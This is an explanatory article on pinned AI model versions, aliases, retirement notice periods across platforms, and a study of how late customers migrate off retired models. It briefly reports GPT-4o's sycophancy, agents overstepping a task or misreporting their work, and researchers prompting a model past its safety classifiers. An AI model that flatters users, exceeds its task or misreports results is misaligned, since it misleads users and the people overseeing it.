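# Pinned AI model versions, retirement schedules and the spread of safety fixes

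## What is a pinned model version, and which safety fixes need a new one?

A pinned model version is a fixed release of an AI model that a business specifies in its software so that the model doesn't change when the developer releases newer ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers pin versions of their GPT, Claude and Gemini models, and all three eventually shut old versions down. Pinning is an ordinary precaution in software engineering. It affects AI safety because developers make some safety improvements through training, and those improvements exist only in the newer model, so a business that stays on an old version doesn't get them.

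### Weights, APIs and snapshots

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer combines with the incoming text to work out a reply. Training sets the weights. The model does not learn from the requests it answers afterwards, so a customer can use the same weights in October as in March. A developer that wants the model itself to respond differently has to train it further, which produces a second set of weights alongside the first.

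Customers of the leading commercial models hardly ever hold the weights. They send requests through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format in which one program asks another for something over the internet. The customer's software sends some text to the developer's servers along with the name of a model, the servers run that model, and the reply comes back. In OpenAI's sample code for beginners the name sits in a field of its own, `model="gpt-5"`, next to the text of the request. Pinning is a matter of what the customer writes in that field:

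```
model="gpt-4o-2024-08-06"    # a snapshot
model="gpt-5-mini"           # an alias
```

A snapshot is a fixed set of model weights offered under its own name, which often includes a date. Pinning means requesting a snapshot by that name. A customer who writes `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` gets the version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024 for as long as OpenAI keeps it running. An alias is a name that the model's developer can redirect, so the same code may use different weights from one day to the next. `gpt-5-mini` currently points to `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07`, the only snapshot listed on OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-5 mini*. Both names now give the same weights, but OpenAI decides when to point the alias to different ones.

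The absence of a date no longer means that an Anthropic model name is an alias. Up to the Claude 4.5 generation, Anthropic put dates on its snapshots (`claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`) and kept the undated short form as an alias. It dropped the dates from the 4.6 generation on, so `claude-opus-4-6` is a snapshot even though it looks like one of the old aliases. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes the belief that it is not a snapshot as a common misconception. It says that the name maps to a single set of weights, that Anthropic does not update those weights, and that any new version gets a new name. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists the name separately in its retirement table, with a switch-off no earlier than 5 February 2027.

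OpenAI's recent model names don't reliably show whether a version is pinned, so customers have to look them up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, the undated `gpt-6-astra`. The similar-looking `gpt-5.6` is an alias for `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### Why customers pin

Businesses adapt much of their own work to the model they build on, including their prompts (the standing instructions they send), the code that reads the replies, and the tests they use to decide whether a feature is ready to ship. A new model can disrupt any of these even if it is better on average. OpenAI has given this as its reason for allowing pinning. A user in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quoted the company as saying that most of its metrics improve with a new release but some tasks may get worse.

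Early customers learned this from bad experience, because providers could update a model without changing its name. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) tested how well five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023 sorted online comments into toxic and non-toxic. It used four differently worded prompts and two collections of comments, and treated every pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8 percent of the combinations of prompt and update, and in most of those it fell by more than 5 percent.

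OpenAI actually made one of the updates behind an alias, moving `gpt-3.5-turbo` from a March 2023 snapshot to a June 2023 one with no visible change in customers' software. On one collection of comments, accuracy with the simplest prompt fell from 76.7 to 67.1 percent across that change, while accuracy with a prompt that included two worked examples rose from 73.3 to 77.4 percent. In the other collection, discussions among programmers on GitHub, toxic discussions made up only 42.5 percent of the set but accounted for 90 percent of the answers that went from right to wrong across the updates. A moderation service that unknowingly received such an update could have started letting abuse through.

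The 58.8 percent figure is a poor guide to models in 2026 because it comes from one task and old models, and several of the pairs compare quite different kinds of model. The more durable result is that a single update helped one prompt and hurt another, so a customer cannot tell from the developer's announcement whether an update will help or hurt its own application.

Researchers pin models for a related reason. In *Feature Request*, another thread on the OpenAI forum, users asked for a dated snapshot of a GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour would not change after they had published results based on it. They also wanted the hidden instructions that OpenAI puts before the conversation to stay fixed, but did not ask to see them.

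Customers who pin a model version are mostly following the developers' own advice. In October 2025 Anthropic described aliases as handy for experiments and advised customers to name specific versions in production, meaning software that real users depend on. Google also says that most production applications should use a specific stable model, but it makes a looser promise, saying only that stable models "usually" do not change.

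### What pinning leaves free to change

Pinning a model version fixes its weights but not the software that runs them. Anthropic lists three parts of that software that it may change without changing the version's name: the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them, and the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes. The company warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and says they are the most likely cause when a pinned model starts acting differently.

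OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records examples of different sizes. On 3 February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40 percent faster and said the weights were unchanged. On 13 March, it repaired GPT-5.4's image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers the language model can use, and told customers they did not need to do anything. A bigger repair followed on 25 September, when OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had degraded GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna since their release three days earlier. It kept the same model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. It did not say whether the fix changed the weights or only the code around them.

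This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's older promise in the forum thread not to change a pinned model in any way that affects its outputs. But the looseness is useful for safety because it lets a developer add new protections around a model that customers have pinned.

### Four ways to deliver a safety fix

A developer that finds a safety fault in a model it already sells can respond in four ways, which it can combine.

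| What the developer does | Whom it protects | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an outer safeguard | Everyone who calls the model, pinned or not | As soon as the change goes live |
| Points an alias at a corrected snapshot | Customers who wrote the alias | About a week to a month after the snapshot's release, if the developer moves the alias at all |
| Releases a new snapshot and waits | Customers who choose to move | Whenever each of them moves |
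| Switches the old snapshot off | Everyone still on it loses the faulty model, but most get the fix only by moving | The same day in an emergency, otherwise after a notice period |

**An outer safeguard** is a protection placed around the model, such as a filter on requests or replies, or a rule that sends certain requests elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but is available for general use because it has stronger safeguards. The most important are its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs, such as those involving hacking. When a classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead.

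Amazon researchers soon found a way of prompting Fable 5 past these checks. The US government learned of it and imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic took the model offline. Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and restored access on 1 July under the same model name. Businesses that had written `claude-fable-5` into their software therefore got the new protection without changing their code. Anthropic spent the 19 days building the classifier and dealing with the government, not waiting for customers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, also from Anthropic, explains that an August revision of the biology classifiers reached customers in the same way, and that blocked requests now go to the newer Opus 5.

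Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that automated checks run on every request, but a blocked API request is rerouted to Opus 4.8 only if the customer asked for this in that request. Otherwise the software receives a refusal. They warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. Anthropic also acknowledged that the June classifier flags harmless coding and debugging work more often, so customers who pinned a version to avoid surprises can still have harmless requests blocked unexpectedly.

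**Pointing an alias at a corrected snapshot** delivers new weights to customers who let the developer choose their version. OpenAI released four audio snapshots on 15 December 2025 and moved the matching aliases, including `gpt-realtime-mini`, to them on 13 January 2026, 29 days later. Customers could still use the older snapshots. Anthropic said it usually moved its older aliases within about a week. Google gives two weeks' notice by e-mail before it changes the model behind `gemini-flash-latest`. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, which resells OpenAI's models, customers can choose to stay on a version, upgrade whenever a new default appears, or upgrade when the old version expires, according to Microsoft's *Model versions*.

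Aliases deliver only some safety fixes. Developers do not always move an alias to the newest snapshot. According to a list that a forum user compiled in *Clarification needed*, `gpt-4o` still pointed to the August 2024 snapshot in 2026, although OpenAI had released a newer one in November 2024. Most aliases also stay within one model. OpenAI will switch off `gpt-5-mini` and the snapshot behind it on 11 December 2026, and recommends GPT-6.1 Terra as the replacement instead of redirecting the old name there. A fix trained into the GPT-6 family therefore never reaches a customer through `gpt-5-mini`. The alias `chat-latest` does move between generations because it follows whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI published six versions of it between May and November 2026, but discourages production customers from using it.

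The newest models may not have aliases. Anthropic accepts them only for some models before the 4.6 generation, and OpenAI lists none for GPT-6 Astra. Calling either company's latest model by its ordinary name therefore pins the version, even if the caller didn't intend to.

Developers therefore normally deliver a fix that changes the weights by **releasing a new snapshot and waiting** for customers to switch. On the day of release, the fix protects new customers and those who switch immediately. Everyone else keeps using the old weights until they decide to switch. The switch itself is a one-line edit, but the retesting can take far longer.

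**Switching the old snapshot off** is the only one of the four that ends all use of the faulty weights. A developer can do it without delay. When the export controls of 12 June 2026 took effect immediately, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody because it could not reliably tell users' nationality, though the cause was a legal order and not a fault in the weights. Developers normally give notice, at least 60 days at Anthropic and six months for OpenAI's generally available models, but OpenAI reserves a faster timetable for safety concerns.

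Retiring a model does not always move its customers to a newer one, however. On Anthropic's API, a request to a retired model returns an error, and the customer's application stays broken until someone picks a successor. Azure is a partial exception, because it moves deployments to a newer version if they are set to upgrade automatically.

### Faults that a filter handles badly

Pinning matters for safety mainly because outer safeguards cannot deal with every fault. They work best when the danger is visible in the text itself, as with a request for malware. Other faults lie in how the model weighs considerations, and these usually need a weight-level fix, which means further training and a new snapshot.

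Flattery of the user, which researchers call sycophancy, is the best-known case. A GPT-4o update in April 2025 made ChatGPT too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, beyond flattery, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The reply "that sounds like a good plan" is right for a sound plan but harmful for a reckless one, so a filter would have to assess the plan, which the model is already doing badly. Blocking the reply would not help much either, because the user would still lack the franker answer they needed. A slight tilt towards agreement across millions of conversations may also leave no single reply bad enough to block.

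Changing a model's instructions can reduce flattery. OpenAI first changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing text placed before each conversation, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) on his blog. The change took effect the same night and reduced the flattery, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version the next day. But a business using the API generally writes its own standing instructions, so a change to ChatGPT's doesn't help it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists longer-term remedies, starting with changes to the core training techniques. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, explained why training matters in remarks reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). He said that flattery learned in training is part of the model's weights and can't simply be switched off.

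Two more faults of this kind matter for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software: going beyond what the user asked for, and giving a misleading account of the work. Deleting a folder is correct if the user wanted it gone, and "all the tests pass" is false only if some of them failed, so a filter that sees only the command or the sentence has little evidence to judge by. OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-6 Astra* presents respect for task boundaries and transparent communication as strengths of the new model, and customers who want them have to move to it.

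OpenAI also added a check for these faults outside the model when it released GPT-6 Astra. The check monitors agents' work for signs of misalignment, or behaviour that the user or developer didn't intend, and can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. It covers only supported requests and runs asynchronously, alongside the work, so an agent may already have deleted the folder before the check raises an alert or stops the conversation.

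## How do developers announce and carry out a retirement?

A customer who has pinned a model can ignore every newer version until the developer switches the old one off. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all announce these switch-offs, but their notice has ranged from none to a year. Some cloud platforms also keep selling a model after its developer switches it off.

### From release to retirement

Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement followed the usual sequence. Anthropic released the model on 29 September 2025 and promised not to retire it before 29 September 2026. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic deprecated the model, meaning that it announced a switch-off date while the model still worked. It notified developers who were using the model and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Anthropic retired the model on 30 November, after a 61-day notice period, and requests for it now return a "not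 found" error.

Some developers have a legacy stage before deprecation, in which the model gets no more updates but has no retirement date yet. Deprecation can also bring restrictions. In October 2025 Anthropic closed deprecated models to new customers and warned that they would probably be less reliable than active ones. It now says only that it no longer recommends deprecated models.

Companies use these words differently, which can mislead anyone comparing dates. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells models from many developers through its Bedrock platform, calls the notice period "Legacy". Snowflake, a data platform that also offers other companies' models, uses "deprecation date" for the day requests start to fail. Microsoft sells models through an Azure service called Foundry, whose programming interface labels a model `Deprecating` during its notice period and `Deprecated` once it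 has stopped working.

Customers mostly learn of a retirement by e-mail. OpenAI also adds a `shutdown_date` field to the list of models that software can request, so businesses can check for upcoming shutdowns automatically. Anthropic e-mails customers of its own API but tells those who use Claude through a cloud platform to look up the dates that apply to them.

### Notice periods

| Platform | Minimum notice | Requests after retirement | Ways to keep the model longer |
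|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | Fail | Dedicated capacity, in some cases |
| Anthropic API | 60 days | Fail | None listed |
| Google Gemini API | Advance notice of no stated length | Fail, or go to a newer model | None listed |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days for generally available models, 30 for previews | Go to a newer model on standard deployments, unless the customer opted out | None |
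| Amazon Bedrock | Six months for most models, 45 days for some launched since 7 September 2026 | Fail | Private arrangement with the model's developer |

OpenAI's six-month minimum applies to its ordinary finished models. Specialised variants include models tuned for chat or coding, and previews are early releases that OpenAI advises businesses not to depend on. All these minimums hold "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In the August 2026 version of its policy, *Deprecations*, OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such a case. The November version no longer included that promise.

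OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the safety exception. Its published history of retirements runs from 2022 to July 2026, and no entry gives a safety fault as the reason. That includes the retirement with the shortest notice, which was three days for the Codex coding models in March 2023. Customers therefore know that OpenAI may retire a model quickly for safety reasons, but they have no precedent for how much notice they would get.

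OpenAI has also given less notice than its own rule seems to require. On 14 October 2026 it deprecated GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each, and set their shutdown for 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice for models that look neither specialised nor experimental. OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period when it listed them.

Anthropic promised more in autumn 2024 than it does now. It gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year away and promised at least six months' notice of any retirement, except for the Claude 1 family, which got 60 days because few customers still used it. Anthropic kept to six months for the next two rounds of retirements, announced in January and June 2025.

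Anthropic first gave shorter notice on 13 August 2025, when it announced that it would retire both Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshots on 22 October. It later moved the date to 28 October, which extended the notice to 76 days. By late October, it was promising a minimum of only 60 days' notice for every public model. Of the seven rounds of retirements announced from then until November 2026, six gave 60 to 62 days' notice and one gave 114.

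Anthropic still sets an earliest retirement date for each model, usually a year after release and now worded as "not sooner than". Customers can rely on a model being available until that date, but the date is a poor predictor of when Anthropic will retire it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on their earliest dates, while Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date in October 2026 and was still active in December.

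**Google** also publishes earliest dates and has moved several of them. In a note quoted in a Hacker News discussion with mijoharas, Google describes the dates as the earliest possible and promises to announce the exact date in advance. In *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer who expected a shutdown on 31 March 2026 noticed that the documentation now gave 1 June, which turned out to be correct.

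Gemini 2.5 Pro's retirement was more confusing. In December 2025, the Chinese edition of Google's deprecations page, *Gemini 弃用*, gave June 2026 as the earliest retirement date. Google Cloud, the company's platform for larger businesses, later moved its own date for the model to 16 October. On 18 September, Google told Gemini API users that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay "until further notice". It deprecated 2.5 Pro on the API on 2 November, according to the copy of Google's changelog in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, and ended access on 1 December.

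Google's two platforms can also give different retirement information for the same model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer found a retirement date of 20 October 2026 on the cloud platform and none on the Gemini API.

### Automatic moves to a newer model

Since 1 December, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and charged 3.8 Flash prices for them, rather than letting them fail. It had begun doing the same for other generally available models on 8 October, sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash.

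Once the model is retired, this rerouting makes its pinned name an alias for a newer model. A business therefore gets the newer weights, and any safety fixes in them, even if nobody there reads the e-mail or edits the code. But the business may then be running a model it has never tested. Google warns that the successors to its 2.5 models no longer accept some older settings, so some rerouted requests may still fail.

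Azure offers optional automatic upgrades, which move a deployment to a newer model. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft upgraded standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots, including `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, to GPT-5.1. Customers who turn automatic upgrades off keep the old model until it retires, and then their deployment stops working. Customers who pay for reserved capacity always have to migrate their deployments themselves. Microsoft does not extend retirement dates, and it reserves the right to retire a model early because of a security or compliance problem.

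Microsoft's advice on these settings could slow safety fixes where they matter most. *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) recommends immediate automatic upgrades for low-risk applications, upgrades at expiry for important ones, and manual upgrades with formal certification for high-risk or regulated ones. The last recommendation makes sense as protection against unexpected changes, but a fix then reaches high-risk applications only after their owners certify the new model.

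AWS doesn't migrate anyone automatically. Its customers have to change the model name in their own code before the old model goes.

### How long models last

These are the lifetimes of ten models on their developers' own APIs, counted from release or the date in the snapshot's name. For the Gemini models, the end date is the day Google starts redirecting requests.

| Model | Released | Retired or due to retire | Lifetime | Notice |
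|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0613` | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months | 6 months |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
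| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Nearly 5 months | Same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | Same day |

"Same day" means Google's changelog listed the deprecation and the rerouting together. Google doesn't seem to have planned such a short life for Gemini 3.7 Flash, because it had advertised an introductory price for the model through 31 December.

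The table exaggerates how much shorter lifetimes are for newer models. A model released in 2026 can appear in the table only if its developer has already withdrawn it or scheduled its withdrawal, so the models that will last longest are missing. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out in February 2026 and will run for at least a year. The very short lifetimes also all belong to Google models, which Google can replace quickly because its customers' requests keep working after the switch.

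Because model lifetimes are short, customers also have to switch models repeatedly. In October 2025, Anthropic recommended Claude Sonnet 4.5 to customers leaving Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone who followed that advice had to switch again 13 months later.

The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. OpenAI deprecated GPT-5 in June 2026 and gave customers until December to leave. In August it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who followed the August recommendation promptly would therefore have ended up on an older model than one who waited until November. Microsoft tries to avoid this by choosing the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before a retirement, reasoning that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers move.

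### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI shut down ten models that were still in service, six months and a day after announcing the shutdown on 22 April. The models spanned several generations: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first GPT-4o snapshot, GPT-4.1 nano, the reasoning models o1, o1-pro, o3-mini and o4-mini, and an image generator. On 23 July OpenAI had removed specialised variants and previews with three months' notice.

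The October shutdown also ended customers' fine-tuned models, versions that OpenAI had trained further on a customer's own examples. OpenAI withdrew those built on six older models, including `babbage-002` and `davinci-002`, whose original versions it had scheduled to shut down a month earlier. A customer who has lost a fine-tuned model can't just put a new name in the code, because the replacement hasn't had the extra training. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. Since July 2026, only organisations that had recently used a fine-tuned model have been able to train another, and from 6 January 2027 no organisation will be able to.

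In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers pointed out mistakes in the announcement. The announcement named the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the snapshot behind it, and gave an October retirement date for a GPT-4 preview that OpenAI had already shut down in March. OpenAI also had to correct a statement that it was withdrawing a widely used model for searching text.

One speech model, `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20`, disappeared from the July list and then came back. In August OpenAI recorded it as shut down on 23 July, but in November OpenAI listed it as still running, with a shutdown date of 6 January 2027. Customers have no better guide than OpenAI's published dates, but they need to check them more than once.

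### Cloud platforms keep their own dates

Many businesses use a model through a cloud or data platform instead of the developer's API, and those platforms often have different retirement dates. Anthropic's dates cover the services it operates, including Claude on Microsoft Foundry. Amazon sets its own dates for Claude on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version it manages.

| Model | Date on the developer's API | Date on another platform | Difference |
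|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | Bedrock in Canada: 27 November 2026 | 16 months later |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | Bedrock in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore: 13 November 2026 | Over 12 months later |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | Snowflake: 31 March 2026 | 5 months later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | Bedrock: 8 April 2027 | 4 months later |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | Microsoft Foundry: 6 February 2027 | 2 months later |
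| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | Microsoft Foundry: 14 October 2026 | 3 months earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not before 5 February 2027 | GitHub Copilot: 1 September 2026 | At least 5 months earlier |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | Snowflake: 16 April 2026 | 6 months earlier |

The Bedrock dates come from AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the Foundry dates from the schedule Microsoft published in mid-2026, and the Snowflake dates from Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026*.

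The long delays on Bedrock result from AWS's rules. For every model launched before 7 September 2026, AWS promises at least 12 months on the platform and at least six months' notice. If a developer and AWS start their notice periods at about the same time, the model stays available about four months longer on Bedrock than on Anthropic's API. AWS's dates also vary by region, which is why the two oldest models in the table remained available so long in a few places. But AWS gave only five or six weeks there between the start of the notice period and the end of service.

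A developer that retires a faulty model on its own API may therefore leave it in use on other platforms. AWS avoids this problem for at least one model. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, including the exception for safety.

Platforms can also remove a model before its developer retires it. GitHub (2026) dropped Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 from its coding assistant Copilot on 1 September, before Anthropic deprecated any of them. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* shows that the company stopped offering Claude Opus 4 on 1 May, six weeks before Anthropic retired it. The data company Databricks gives either 30 or 90 days' notice under its *AI models maintenance policy*, so its customers can get less notice than Anthropic's own.

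### Paying to stay longer

Customers can sometimes pay to keep using an old model. On Bedrock, a model launched before 7 September 2026 can enter "public extended access" after three months of its notice period. Existing customers can then keep using it for at least another three months, usually at a higher price set by the model's developer. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a blog post that cites AWS's price list, gives the extended-access rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from December 2025 as $6 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $30 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 enters extended access on 8 January 2027. AWS's policy for newer models doesn't include extended access.

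A customer wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* that Google Cloud had announced a similarly named arrangement, "Extended Lifecycle Access", for Gemini 2.5 Flash from October 2026. The customer didn't know whether this would keep the model available in Canada, where the business had to process its data.

Access can also continue after the official end. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through the *standard* API, and says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using it. Developers have to ask its sales team, and OpenAI doesn't publish a price or time limit. AWS also allows private arrangements between a customer and a model's developer after a model has left Bedrock. Because these deals are private, outsiders can't tell how many businesses still use a model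 that its developer lists as retired.

OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with the model they came from, but Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running on Foundry until 1 October 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI's shutdown of the snapshot they are built on.

### Why developers retire models

Developers appear to retire models mainly to free up computing capacity. To keep a model available, a developer has to reserve specialised chips that it could use for a newer one. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new releases. When Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026, it said it needed to keep enough capacity for both old and new applications. Microsoft says new models reach some of its regional services only as older ones retire and free up capacity.

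OpenAI said the October shutdown would improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model, and it justified an earlier round of retirements partly by declining use. Some customers in the forum thread didn't accept these reasons. One argued that removing models people had relied on for years made the service less reliable for them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say at the start of their retirement policies that they withdraw old models as "safer and more capable" ones arrive, but neither has listed a specific safety fault as the reason for retiring a particular model. Retirement dates seem to depend mostly on capacity and demand, so a model with a known weakness may stay available as long as one without it.

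## How fast do customers leave an old model?

Customers are slow to leave old models, even though they adopt new ones quickly. On some platforms, a new model handles most of its family's traffic within a month or two of release. But most applications still using an old model when the developer announces its retirement stay on it until it stops working. Those applications are the last to get any safety fix that exists only in newer weights.

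### How Kim measured late migration

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what customers do when a developer retires a model. Kim searched public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits (saved changes to a program). Each commit has a date and usually a short message describing the change, so a message about replacing Claude 3 Haiku shows when that project switched models.

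The search covered January 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For 3,933 of those, the shutdown date had already passed, so Kim could tell whether the migration came after the shutdown. Kim calls these late migrations "reactive". OpenAI shut down ten models on 23 October 2026, too late for the study to include.

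Matching commits by keyword produces many errors, so two graduate researchers independently read 300 of the matched commits. They agreed that only 62 percent were genuine migrations. Many of the rest updated a list of models or documentation. These false matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, which made customers seem to migrate earlier than they did. When Kim corrected for this, the estimated share of late migrations rose from 72 percent to 82 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 79 to 84).

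### Four in five migrations were late

The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Kim seems to have calculated that median from the uncorrected data, so the true figure is probably higher. Only 9 percent of the late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, 27 percent within a month, and 55 percent within three months.

After a shutdown, an application's requests to the old model fail, so those days don't add to its time on the old weights. About four in five of these projects still had the old model in their code when the notice period ended, which is the important finding for safety fixes. The ones in active use had probably relied on it the whole time.

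The 82 percent figure overstates how many working applications broke, though. The two researchers classed 40 percent of the genuine late migrations as repairs to software in use, 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14 percent as tidying of model lists. Some projects had stopped calling the model before the shutdown and only cleaned up their code afterwards. Others weren't in use, or their programmers didn't mention the fault in the message. If 82 percent of migrations were late and 40 percent of those were repairs, about a third of all migrations clearly fixed something the shutdown had broken.

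Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. The uncorrected late share was 72 percent for projects with no GitHub stars and 74 percent for those with 100 or more. Experience didn't help much either. Kim found 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, and their late share was 73 percent both at the first retirement and at later ones. With so few projects, Kim could rule out only a change of more than about 13 percentage points. The projects did make repairs sooner, with the median falling from 45 days after the shutdown to 22.

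Some failures were hard to notice. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the program hid the error from users, for example by showing an apologetic chat message or an empty result. One dog breed identification app answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Another project's AI analysis failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Does longer notice help?

Late migration was most common where notice was shortest. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and after correction, 89 percent of migrations away from its models were late. The share was 66 percent for OpenAI's models and 64 percent for Google's. OpenAI gave a year's notice before it shut down its Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, in August 2026, and only 13 percent of migrations away from that service were late.

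Kim estimated the relationship with a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It uses odds, the number of late migrations for each one on time:

log(odds of a late migration) = constant − 1.36 × log(days of notice)

Kim's corrected estimate is 1.36, and the uncorrected one is 1.52. On these figures, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by 61 to 65 percent. If 89 percent of migrations are late with 60 days' notice (odds of about 8 to 1), the corrected estimate implies that about 65 percent would be late with 180 days' notice and about 41 percent with a year's.

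The results for individual retirements give much weaker support for this pattern. These are the uncorrected shares for OpenAI and Anthropic retirements with at least 20 commits:

| Retired model or service | Developer | Days of notice | Late migrations | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 86% | 218 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 61 | 84% | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 79% | 750 |
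| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 62 | 97% | 308 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 76 | 91% | 335 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 114 | 98% | 53 |
| DALL·E 2 and 3 | OpenAI | 179 | 81% | 37 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | OpenAI | 181 | 59% | 85 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 182 | 79% | 29 |
| GPT-4 vision preview | OpenAI | 183 | 97% | 113 |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | OpenAI | 234 | 71% | 105 |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 13–14% | 217 |

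Anthropic gave all the notices under 115 days and OpenAI gave all the longer ones, so the effect of notice length is hard to separate from other differences between the two companies' customers. Among Anthropic's models, the one with the longest notice had the highest late share. Four of OpenAI's retirements had almost exactly six months' notice, and their late shares ranged from 59 to 97 percent.

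Only the Assistants API had a late share below half. Leaving it required developers to rewrite code, not just change a model's name, which Kim acknowledges may have encouraged them to plan ahead. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a year's notice can work, but weak evidence that six months works much better than two.

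Kim also looked at Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose shutdown Google postponed in early March 2026 from 31 March to 1 June. Migrations fell only from 28.5 to 23.5 a week in the four weeks after the news, and stayed between 23 and 29 a week from February to July. If customers worked to deadlines, migrations should have slowed more after the postponement and jumped around the June shutdown. By contrast, in the week after Anthropic's shutdowns of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Opus 4.1, fixes ran at 25 times their earlier weekly rate.

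Kim suggests that a movable shutdown date creates neither a rush beforehand nor a wave of repairs afterwards. But Google may have switched Gemini 2.0 Flash off gradually, or the projects in the sample may not have depended on it much. The search method may also have hidden a spike, because Kim kept at most 200 to 300 results from each search period, and searches for this model were the most likely to reach that limit.

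Google doesn't archive its announcement dates, so Kim left the company out of the main regression. Adding Google, assuming its finished models had a year's notice, reduced the estimated effect from 1.36 to 0.95.

### Small changes, and usually to the same developer's model

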